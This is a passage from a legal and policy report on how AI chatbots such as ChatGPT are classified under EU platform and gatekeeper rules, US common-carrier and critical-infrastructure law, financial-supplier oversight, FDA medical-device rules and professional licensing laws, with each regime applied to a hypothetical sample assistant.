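The advertising duty came in the same month that OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users of ChatGPT's free and cheaper plans. Researcher access may matter most to news publishers. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, is already using it to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate that chatbot users click through to sources 95.7% less often than users of traditional search. It got the figure through a publishers' association, which has an interest in the result. Data from OpenAI would allow a more independent check.

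The Commission now supervises ChatGPT's compliance in cooperation with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's main EU company is in Ireland. It can investigate how the service works and fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Act sets no deadline for finishing a case, and the Commission fined Temu, a shopping site, two years after designating it in May 2024. At the same pace, OpenAI's first fine would come in the second half of 2028.

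Complying may cost more than many fines. Verfassungsblog gives estimates of $150 million to €260 million a year for a single large platform. It also warns that such costs could deter new competitors, although small firms don't face them until they grow past the user threshold.

### A possible gatekeeper designation

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Digital Markets Act could come next. Under that law, the Commission designates firms as gatekeepers for particular "core platform services". The fixed list of these services includes online search engines and virtual assistants but not generative AI, so the Commission would have to classify ChatGPT again under a different statute.

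The test is also harder to meet. The law presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it passes a financial threshold, such as a market value of at least €75 billion, and a user threshold. To pass the second, its service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. OpenAI's value is well above the financial threshold, but ChatGPT search still had fewer than 45 million users in early 2025. If the two laws' counts are roughly comparable, 2025 is the first year that could qualify, and the presumption could not apply until after 2027. The Commission can act sooner through a market investigation, but it must then establish the firm's position without the presumption.

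The European Commission might prefer the virtual assistant label, which could cover plain chat. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, published in April 2026, the Commission concluded that the law needed no amendment and promised to assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants.

Whichever label the Commission picks, it will have to explain its choice more fully than it did in its August press release. Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation* reports that an EU court struck down a gatekeeper designation partly because the Commission had not sufficiently justified classifying Marketplace as an intermediation service. Meta had changed the service shortly before the designation, and the Commission had not analysed the effect of those changes. Chatbots' features change so often that the Commission could easily make the same mistake with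 them.

At present, OpenAI could seek access to Google's search data. The Commission's April 2026 proposals for sharing that data covered rankings, queries, clicks and views, according to EU Reporter's *Commission proposes measures to Google on sharing search engine data* (2026). If OpenAI were itself designated a gatekeeper for search, it would have to give its own rivals the same kind of access.

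### Applying the test to the sample assistant

The sample assistant accepts questions on any subject and searches the open web, so by the Commission's reasoning it is a search engine. Its search feature has 50 million monthly users in the EU, so it is also a very large search engine. The developer earns $2 billion a year, so the largest possible fine would be $120 million.

The method of counting could decide the case at 50 million users, but not at 159 million. The Act counts people who submit a query and see indexed information in response. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every user of a chatbot that automatically determines when to search, which could raise the sample assistant's total but not lower it. The developer would want to exclude anyone whose questions never triggered a search. MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026) reports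 that Google is already in court over how to count users of its Shopping service.

The developer could also make the assistant search less often, for example only when a user presses a button. That might bring the count below 45 million, but the Commission would end the designation only after the count had stayed there for a full year.

If the assistant gives a wrong drug dose that it found on a website, the error clearly belongs in the developer's risk assessment, but an error from the model's parameters belongs there only if chat without web search counts as a related system. The assistant isn't currently an online platform, but a public gallery of user-made versions could make it one, with a separate user count.

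These rules mostly don't cover the developer's business customers. A hospital's triage tool doesn't search the web, and a bank's assistant that searches only the bank's own documents doesn't search "all websites". If X built the model into its social network, X would have to assess the risks under its existing designation. The model itself is neither a search engine nor a platform, although the AI Act imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose models.

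## Infrastructure and common carriers

A business that builds software on another company's model depends on that company much as it depends on its phone company, so some lawyers and economists call the leading models infrastructure. The word has three legal meanings, which give power to different authorities.

A common carrier, such as a telephone company, must serve any customer on fair terms. A public utility has a similar duty, and a commission often has to approve its prices. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would badly damage a country's security, economy or public health. Its operators have duties to prevent attacks and breakdowns. A critical supplier is a firm that many regulated businesses rely on, such as the cloud company that runs banks' software. Financial regulators may check that the supplier's service is reliable, even though it isn't a bank.

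### Broadband's changing category

Between 2002 and 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved broadband into or out of the common carrier category three times, although the statutory definitions had not changed since Congress wrote them in 1996. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", while an "information service" offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information, among other things. Only a telecommunications service makes its provider a common carrier. As the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) explains, carriers must charge reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to their networks and pay into a universal service fund.

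In 2002 the FCC ruled that cable companies offered only an information service, because subscribers bought internet access as one product rather than buying a data line separately. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling six to three in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). It found the word "offering" ambiguous and deferred to the FCC under *Chevron*. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that says it doesn't offer delivery but will bake a pizza and bring it to your house.

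The FCC then found that it had given up most of its power. In 2008 it ordered Comcast to stop slowing file-sharing traffic. According to Judge Tatel's opinion for the D.C. Circuit, the FCC admitted that no statute expressly covered such practices and relied on "ancillary" authority, a power to do what its other functions require. The court rejected that argument in 2010. The FCC tried again with general rules against blocking and discrimination, and in 2014 the same court held that the FCC could impose such duties only on common carriers.

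In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. The D.C. Circuit upheld the change, finding that the record supported the FCC's view of how consumers saw the service (Justia, *Internet Law Opinion Summaries*). After a change of president, the FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom Order* (2018) reversed the reclassification, and in 2019 the court upheld that too. Judge Millett agreed only because *Brand X* required it, and worried that the result was "unhinged from the realities of modern broadband service" (quoted in Techdirt, *Court Says FCC Can't Stop States From Protecting Net Neutrality*, 2019).

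The FCC lost one part of the 2019 case. Because it had disclaimed the power to regulate broadband as a carrier service, it could not impose a general ban on state net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat internet traffic equally. California had passed such a law in 2018, and the Ninth Circuit let it stand in 2022. The FCC could face the same difficulty if it tries to displace state AI laws, as the December 2025 executive order asks it to consider.

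| From | Category | What the FCC could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Information service | Act where its other duties required it | Impose carrier duties on cable broadband |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Ban blocking, slowing and paid priority | Little, though it chose not to regulate prices |
| 2018 | Information service | Make providers disclose their practices | Ban blocking, or stop every state from doing so |
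| 2024 | Telecommunications service | On paper, much the same as in 2015 | Enforce the new rules, because a court suspended them |
| January 2025 | Information service | Much the same as in 2018 | Restore carrier duties without a new statute |

The Sixth Circuit decided the last step without deferring to the FCC, since *Loper Bright* had ended *Chevron* six months earlier. *Brand X* did not bind the court, because that case had upheld the FCC's 2002 ruling and this one concerned its 2024 order. The court concluded that a provider offers an information service if it gives customers the "capability" to retrieve information, even if another company stores it. Under that reading, broadband providers qualified because their customers can, for example, retrieve a film from Netflix's computers. The court also relied on Congress's stated policy of leaving the internet largely unregulated, and on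 the FCC's own position in 1998.

The FCC objected that this reading would turn telephone calls into an information service, since a caller retrieves information from a friend. The court answered that the statute refers to stored information, not thoughts in someone's mind. This answers the objection for conversations, but less obviously for voicemail and call menus, which the FCC also raised.

The decision leaves the FCC with no general, direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). In *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), EPIC regrets the loss of rules that would probably have stopped providers from selling customers' location data without consent. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws remain in effect.

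A chatbot is much easier to classify than broadband because it plainly generates and transforms information. Even the FCC, which read "information service" narrowly in its 2024 order, counted machine learning as one, and the Sixth Circuit observed that everyone agreed on that point. The FCC therefore can't classify a chatbot's developer as a common carrier under the current statute.

### Duties to keep systems secure

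In the US, binding security duties for critical infrastructure mostly come from each sector's own regulator, if it has one. The federal government lists 16 critical sectors, including communications and information technology, but that designation doesn't by itself give a regulator much power.

Telephone networks clearly belong on the list, but their security duties have not stayed in place. Ramzanali (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had breached at least eight American carriers. The FCC required carriers to secure their networks in January 2025, but in November, under a new chairman, it reversed the requirement and relied on voluntary commitments. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, wants Congress to make such duties compulsory and to require government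 testing of AI models before release.

The EU attaches duties more directly to the services it lists. Its NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity lists cloud services, data centres and search engines, among others. Their providers must manage security risks and send national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident.

### Suppliers to banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising technology firms as infrastructure. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical based on its importance to the financial system, the activities it supports and how easily its customers could replace it.

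The authorities made the first designations in November 2025, using registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They chose 19 firms. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services among them. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says the list also includes data centre and network companies.

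OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier ask for designation, and a developer may find it useful to show cautious banks that it has one official overseer.

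A designated firm gets a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. The firm may decline a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service. A firm that obstructs an inspection or withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A firm from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within a year if it wants to keep its financial customers. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control these rules give over American cloud companies, since some of the designated firms are only their EU subsidiaries.

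The UK has a similar regime under a 2023 statute, passed after the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that financial firms relied on a small number of cloud and other providers (HM Treasury, 2024). The Treasury decides which providers to designate as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, are European companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026).

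Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists the main duties of designated firms, which include testing services against disruptive scenarios and reporting incidents to regulators and affected customers. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* adds that these firms must assess their own compliance every year and meet the regulators to discuss risks. The oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and the FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation. A bank remains responsible for its own contracts and backup plans, and can't cite designation as proof that a supplier is safe.

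In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. With less than a month left, the Treasury had designated no specialist AI developer. Some models may fall partly under both regimes anyway, because banks can buy access to Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The regulators could then ask the cloud company about that service's reliability, but they would have no direct relationship with Anthropic.

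### Should AI providers be carriers or utilities?

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) makes the most detailed case for carrier-like duties. It argues that model developers have a conflict of interest because they supply startups and also compete with them. Its main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that offered users a choice of models, including Claude, and competed with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, though the purchase never went through. Less than a month after the report, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off its direct access to some Claude models within five days, and some frustrated users left for competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

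Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute borrows from the section of the Communications Act that forbids carriers to discriminate unreasonably. A developer would have to give similarly situated customers the same prices, speed and reliability, even when one of them is its own application. It could not charge customers for switching to another model or use their confidential data to compete with them. It could still set its own prices, so the proposal is lighter than utility regulation. Matt Huber and Holly Buck go further in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, arguing that governments could require reasonable rates and access for large AI systems, as they do for utilities. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, others who have discussed or called for related rules include Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it reclassified broadband in 2015, and the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman.

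In his Senate testimony, Ramzanali also cites two historical examples. In 1879 Connecticut added the words "or telephone" to its telegraph law, so the existing duty to serve customers in order covered telephones too. In 1968 the FCC stopped AT&T from excluding other companies' equipment from its network, which helped make the answering machine and the modem possible. The AT&T example is the stronger one for AI because it concerns a supplier blocking products that built on its network. But AT&T's customers usually had no other telephone company to choose, while Windsurf offered more than 20 models.

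That is the main objection to the proposal. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, argues for relying on competition between American AI companies. In its March 2026 framework, the White House also prefers a "light-touch" approach through existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins. Figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite support both sides. The market is very concentrated, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receiving 88% of businesses' spending on access to models in 2025. But OpenAI's share had fallen from half to 27% in two years, which is evidence against a lasting monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of brief monopolies could be worse for startups than one stable one, because a few months' lead can become permanent when technology changes quickly. This is possible, but the same figures show that OpenAI lost its lead.

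A duty to serve every customer could also conflict with safety, since a developer may have good reason to refuse one. Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for fraud, security risks and hostile states. Their draft bill handles hostile states clearly, but its clause on malicious activity, read literally, only excuses developers from protecting against it, when it should let them refuse service to protect against it. The draft also defines a foundation model too broadly. The definition covers any component that uses statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which would include a spam filter, and it has no size threshold, although the argument for the bill is about market power.

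The First Amendment would limit some common-carrier rules for AI. Texas described large social media platforms as common carriers when it restricted their moderation of users' posts, but in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that choosing what to show in a feed is protected expression. A law requiring a model to treat every political viewpoint equally would face a similar challenge. A rule about what a developer charges its business customers, or how quickly it serves them, is much easier to defend because it has little to do with any message.

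Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 discussion draft takes the riskier route. It would require yearly outside audits of high-risk systems for political bias, MeriTalk reports. That is a kind of neutrality duty, but it doesn't give business customers a right to fair access. The Free State Foundation objects to other parts of the draft, including its plans for Department of Energy licensing. An older bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, comes closer to Ramzanali and Rajan's aim because it would stop large platforms from favouring their own products. They think it would probably cover AI models, but only after two federal agencies had designated the service.

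### Applying the three senses to the sample assistant

The sample assistant is an information service in US law, so the FCC can't impose common carrier duties on it. If Congress passed Ramzanali and Rajan's draft, the duties would apply mainly to the access the developer sells to hospitals and banks. The developer could not give a bank slower service because it had invested in that bank's competitor, but it could refuse a customer under US sanctions.

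The developer probably has security duties under the EU's critical infrastructure rules, because NIS2 defines a search engine in almost the same words as the Digital Services Act. If hackers took the assistant offline, the developer would have to warn a national authority within a day. In the US, information technology is a listed critical infrastructure sector, but the listing alone imposes no duties on the developer. The hospitals and banks have their own security duties and would probably pass some of them on to the developer by contract.

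To decide whether the developer is a critical supplier to the financial system, financial authorities would look at the banks' contracts, not at the assistant's 50 million users in the EU. If a few banks use the model to draft emails, its failure would be a nuisance. If most large banks use it to screen payments for fraud and would need months to replace it, the developer is a plausible candidate under both DORA and the UK regime. With revenue of $2 billion, it could owe about $55,000 a day under DORA for obstructing the overseer, or roughly $10 million over six months. That is far less than the $120 million it risks under the Digital Services Act, though losing its banking customers could cost it more than either penalty.

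## Medical device or ordinary software

A developer has a lot of control over whether its application is a medical device, more than it has over whether banks come to depend on its model. The classification depends mainly on the purpose the developer gives the application, so two developers using the same model can have very different legal duties because they describe their products differently.

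### The definition of a device

The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or "other similar or related article" that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or functions. A product that works mainly through chemical action in the body is not a device.

An FDA regulation defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling, according to the agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers. Evidence of that intent can include the product's design, how the firm distributes it and the firm's own words. The law firm Cooley cites a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, in which a federal trial court held that a manufacturer can't escape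 the definition of a device merely by denying that intent. Cooley adds that a disclaimer may even show that the manufacturer knew the law.

General models are harder to assess because they can do many things. In its briefing, the FDA wrote that foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, are generally not intended as devices. But a firm that builds one into a product with a medical purpose may be making a device. The FDA also worried about products that do things outside their intended purpose. For example, a tool for summarising consultations might add a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned. One such error is weak evidence that the maker intends the tool to diagnose, but the maker will have more trouble calling the diagnoses accidental if it sees thousands of them and leaves the tool unchanged.

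### The 2016 exclusions

In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device:

- administrative support for a health facility, such as billing
- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, if it is unrelated to any disease
- electronic patient records
- storage, transfer and display of test results and device data
- decision support for health professionals, if it meets four conditions

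Health technology companies had sought exclusions like these for several years. Marsha Blackburn, then in the House of Representatives, introduced the SOFTWARE Act in 2013, and Senators Michael Bennet and Orrin Hatch later sponsored a similar bill, the MEDTECH Act. IBM, which was selling its Watson system to cancer doctors, and athenahealth, which sold electronic records, lobbied Congress to limit the FDA's power over such software. Supporters argued that rules designed for physical devices would slow software that changes often and leaves decisions to a doctor.

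Congress did not extend the exclusion to decision support in the highest-risk class of devices. It also let the health secretary bring other decision support back under the FDA, after public comment, if the secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The four conditions for decision support

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions, all of which software has to meet. The table gives examples from the guidance.

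| Condition | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Uses a single glucose result from a patient's record | Analyses a glucose sensor's readings every 30 minutes |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses clinical guidelines and the patient's diagnosis | Analyses an X-ray or heart trace instead |
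| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of arthritis treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely mainly on the software | Shows how a patient's details match the treatment guidelines | Sounds an alarm for suspected sepsis |

A chatbot that answers patients fails the condition about health professionals, however good its answers are. The distinction makes sense because a doctor can often spot a bad recommendation that a patient would usually miss. The FDA says software functions that make recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device".

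That sentence is too broad if it means that every such chatbot is a device. A chatbot that fails the condition loses only this exclusion, and it must still have a medical purpose to meet the main definition. A general chatbot therefore doesn't become a device just because patients ask it about their symptoms. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients, such as certain health reminders for people with chronic diseases.

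Selling the chatbot only to doctors would solve one problem but leave others. If a doctor uploaded a photograph of a mole, the chatbot would be analysing a medical image, because the FDA counts even an ordinary photograph as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose.

The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics to suggest follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition because the doctor can't see, among other things, which variables most influenced a recommendation.

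A chatbot could cite a guideline for every suggestion, but the guideline might not be what led the model to that answer. The developer could argue that a doctor who can check the guideline still has the basis for the recommendation. This reading of the statute seems reasonable, because the statute is about whether the doctor can make an independent judgement, but no court has settled the question.

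### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revisions

The FDA published draft guidance on decision support in 2019 and a stricter final version in September 2022. Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* warned that under the final version the FDA might regulate many functions it would have left alone under the draft. In particular, the FDA treated software that gave a doctor one specific answer, instead of a list of options, as directing the doctor's judgement, so such software failed the condition about supporting a health professional.

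Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added requirements not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They had a reasonable argument about software that gives a single answer, because the statute covers software that supports or provides recommendations to a professional and does not expressly require a list.

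On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and general wellness. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They found it unusual that the FDA had made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. The agency reissued the decision-support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

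The FDA still holds that software that gives a specific answer fails the condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules. Its examples show how small changes to a product can make it subject to enforcement again.

| Use by a health professional | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still enforces the rules |
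|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts a patient's future risk | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Infection | Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Back pain | Recommends one course of care for chronic pain | Does so for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology | Drafts a diagnosis from the radiologist's findings | Analyses the scan itself |

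The products in the middle column still meet the legal definition of a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules against them. A future commissioner could start enforcing those rules again without any change in the statute. For more lasting protection, a firm would need a court to rule that Congress excluded its software in 2016. After *Loper Bright*, the court would have to interpret the four conditions for itself.

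The wellness revision mostly affected wearable sensors. To qualify as a wellness product under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product must be low-risk and have only wellness purposes. A wristband that estimates blood pressure to help users judge their activity and recovery can now qualify if its maker has validated the readings. Non-invasive products that estimate blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability can qualify too. A glucose sensor with tiny needles does not qualify, even if its maker markets it only to people without diabetes, because it pierces the skin.

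Classification still depends heavily on wording. An app may claim to "manage stress", but not to treat an anxiety disorder. It may claim that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". A wellness product may also suggest seeing a health professional about an unusual reading, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA changed its policies. McGuireWoods' *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify* says wearables can now do materially more without being regulated as devices, while Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says neither policy update is a wholesale revision. The change is substantial for a company that sells wristbands but much smaller for one whose chatbot diagnoses patients, because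 the FDA kept its position on software that advises patients.

### Generative AI for mental health

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The agency had asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. The committee met on 6 November 2025 and considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

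The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee saw benefits, especially for patients in rural areas with few therapists, but also worried about false statements and missed warning signs. The committee wanted a health professional to examine patients before prescribing the device, and the device to make clear that it wasn't a human therapist.

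The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression by itself, and offering it to children. Members were more comfortable with treatment for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials and thought developers should design separate versions for different age groups.

Such trials are feasible. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes a presentation by Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts. Those models were unsafe or ineffective. The team then had experts write the training material, and the resulting chatbot, Therabot, strongly improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial.

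Speakers at the meeting disagreed about the boundary between wellness and medicine. Diana Zuckerman of the NCHR, a health research group, called the FDA's distinction flawed because vulnerable users can quickly move from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, said existing policy dealt with the main risks. He said Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them.

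A maker can't easily answer Zuckerman's objection by changing its marketing. A conversation about work stress can turn to suicide within a few messages, while the maker's claims about the product stay the same. Repeated warnings may keep the product's official purpose clear, but they don't stop a distressed user from relying on it for care. The committee asked for a clear separation between wellness and medical care, especially for children.

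Some generative AI can reach patients before the FDA authorises it. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO that exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

### General chatbots with health features

The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the November meeting that it would not focus on widely available general tools. But in the 2024 briefing, the FDA listed generative AI that gives patients "patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendations" among the devices it intends to oversee. That description could cover some of what general chatbots do, because they often answer requests for such recommendations.

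MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the FDA's purview. Cooley argues that existing law is more than sufficient to cover chatbots that diagnose or recommend treatment, and that the lack of enforcement probably reflects timing and limited resources. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot character that calls itself a psychiatrist and offers an assessment, and a medical board has also acted against this kind of chatbot. The argument is weaker for a general assistant whose developer makes no medical claim, because the FDA would have to prove a medical purpose from the assistant's design and what the developer knew.

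On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the proposed framework would consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The FDA is considering an evaluation modelled on medical training. A device would first undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety, then show that it works in clinical settings, for example on real patients' records. The agency might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

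The FDA would evaluate the finished device. A firm that builds on someone else's model may not know how the developer trained it, so the FDA suggested that developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models. The agency could then learn something about the underlying model without classifying every general model as a device.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes but that some of the monitoring proposals may need new authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

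*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition.

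Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. The FDA would struggle to provide that oversight under a definition based on intended use, so Congress would probably have to change the law. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

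### Two versions of the sample assistant

Suppose the sample assistant's developer sells two versions that use the same model. It advertises one as a way to sleep better, eat well and manage stress. It tells buyers of the other to describe their symptoms to find out what is wrong and how to treat it.

| | Wellness version | Diagnosis version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Not a device, if its functions match its claims | Medical device |
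| Main federal regulator | Federal Trade Commission, for deceptive claims | FDA |
| Before sale | No FDA review | Probably FDA authorisation, with evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| After sale | Truthful claims; compliance with state law | Registration, quality controls and reports of serious harm |

The wellness version can't rely on its advertising alone, because the FDA also looks at a product's interface and functions. Guidance on treating a disease would take it outside the wellness policy, so the developer would have to train or filter the model to keep it from diagnosing users. If the product isn't a device and software counts as an "article", the Consumer Product Safety Commission might have power over it.

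The diagnosis version can't use the exclusion for decision support because it advises patients. The FDA would place it in one of three risk classes. If it posed a high risk, the developer would need full premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. With a low to moderate risk, the developer could use the simpler clearance process only if a comparable device was already legally on the market. Such a device seems unlikely to exist for a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses across medicine, so the developer would probably need a De Novo classification, the FDA's route for new kinds of lower-risk devices.

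Full approval might also protect the developer from many lawsuits over the design, as it protected the catheter maker in *Riegel*. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned the FDA's advisers that companies might use authorisation to defend themselves against claims by people their devices had harmed.

The hospital's triage tool is much easier to classify than the original public assistant. Its users are health professionals, but in an emergency they may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. For this reason, the FDA's guidance treats software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient as a device. The maker of the triage tool, rather than the developer that supplied a general model, would normally have to seek authorisation.

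### The EU's rule for medical software

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, classification also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, but there is no equivalent exclusion for software that advises professionals. In *Snitem* (2017), decided under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software was a medical device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. In the US, software that gives doctors similar alerts can fall outside the FDA's definition of a device.

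Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least a class IIa device in the EU, so a notified body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The diagnosis version of the sample assistant would need this assessment, unlike the wellness version. If the developer adapted the diagnosis version to give doctors recommendations they could check, it might avoid FDA review but would still need a notified body's assessment in the EU.

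## The practice of medicine or law

An application that falls outside medical device law can still break licensing laws, which regulate who may do a profession's work. In the US, each state decides who may practise medicine or law there. Medical boards, usually made up mostly of doctors, license doctors, and state supreme courts license lawyers.

### What licensing laws forbid

Licensing laws usually prohibit people without a licence from practising the profession and from holding themselves out as licensed, even if they never treat or advise anyone. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which the State Board of Medicine quotes in its petition, forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, use a title such as "physician" or "otherwise hold forth" as authorised to practise. Illinois's Attorney Act similarly bars people without a licence from practising law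 or holding themselves out to provide legal services, "either directly or indirectly".

Holding out is usually easier to prove than practising, because a board needs only the words of the claim. The definitions of practising are so broad that nobody applies them literally. New Jersey's definition of medicine, quoted by Judge Hardiman (2026) in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*, includes offering "by any means or methods to diagnose" a disease, which would cover a neighbour who says a rash looks like poison ivy. The Illinois Supreme Court's 1933 definition of legal practice includes preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

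In legal disputes, much depends on whether someone gave legal information or legal advice. A leaflet about eviction rules is information, while telling a tenant that her landlord's notice is invalid is advice. A chatbot can move from information to advice in one conversation.

A firm that makes a medical device can apply to the FDA for authorisation, but software has no equivalent way to get a professional licence. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America acknowledges in its complaint that ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Examination with a score of 297, but adds that no state has admitted it to practise law. If a court decides that a chatbot is practising a profession, the ruling effectively bans it from doing so unless a licensed person takes responsibility for the work or the state makes an exception.

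### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

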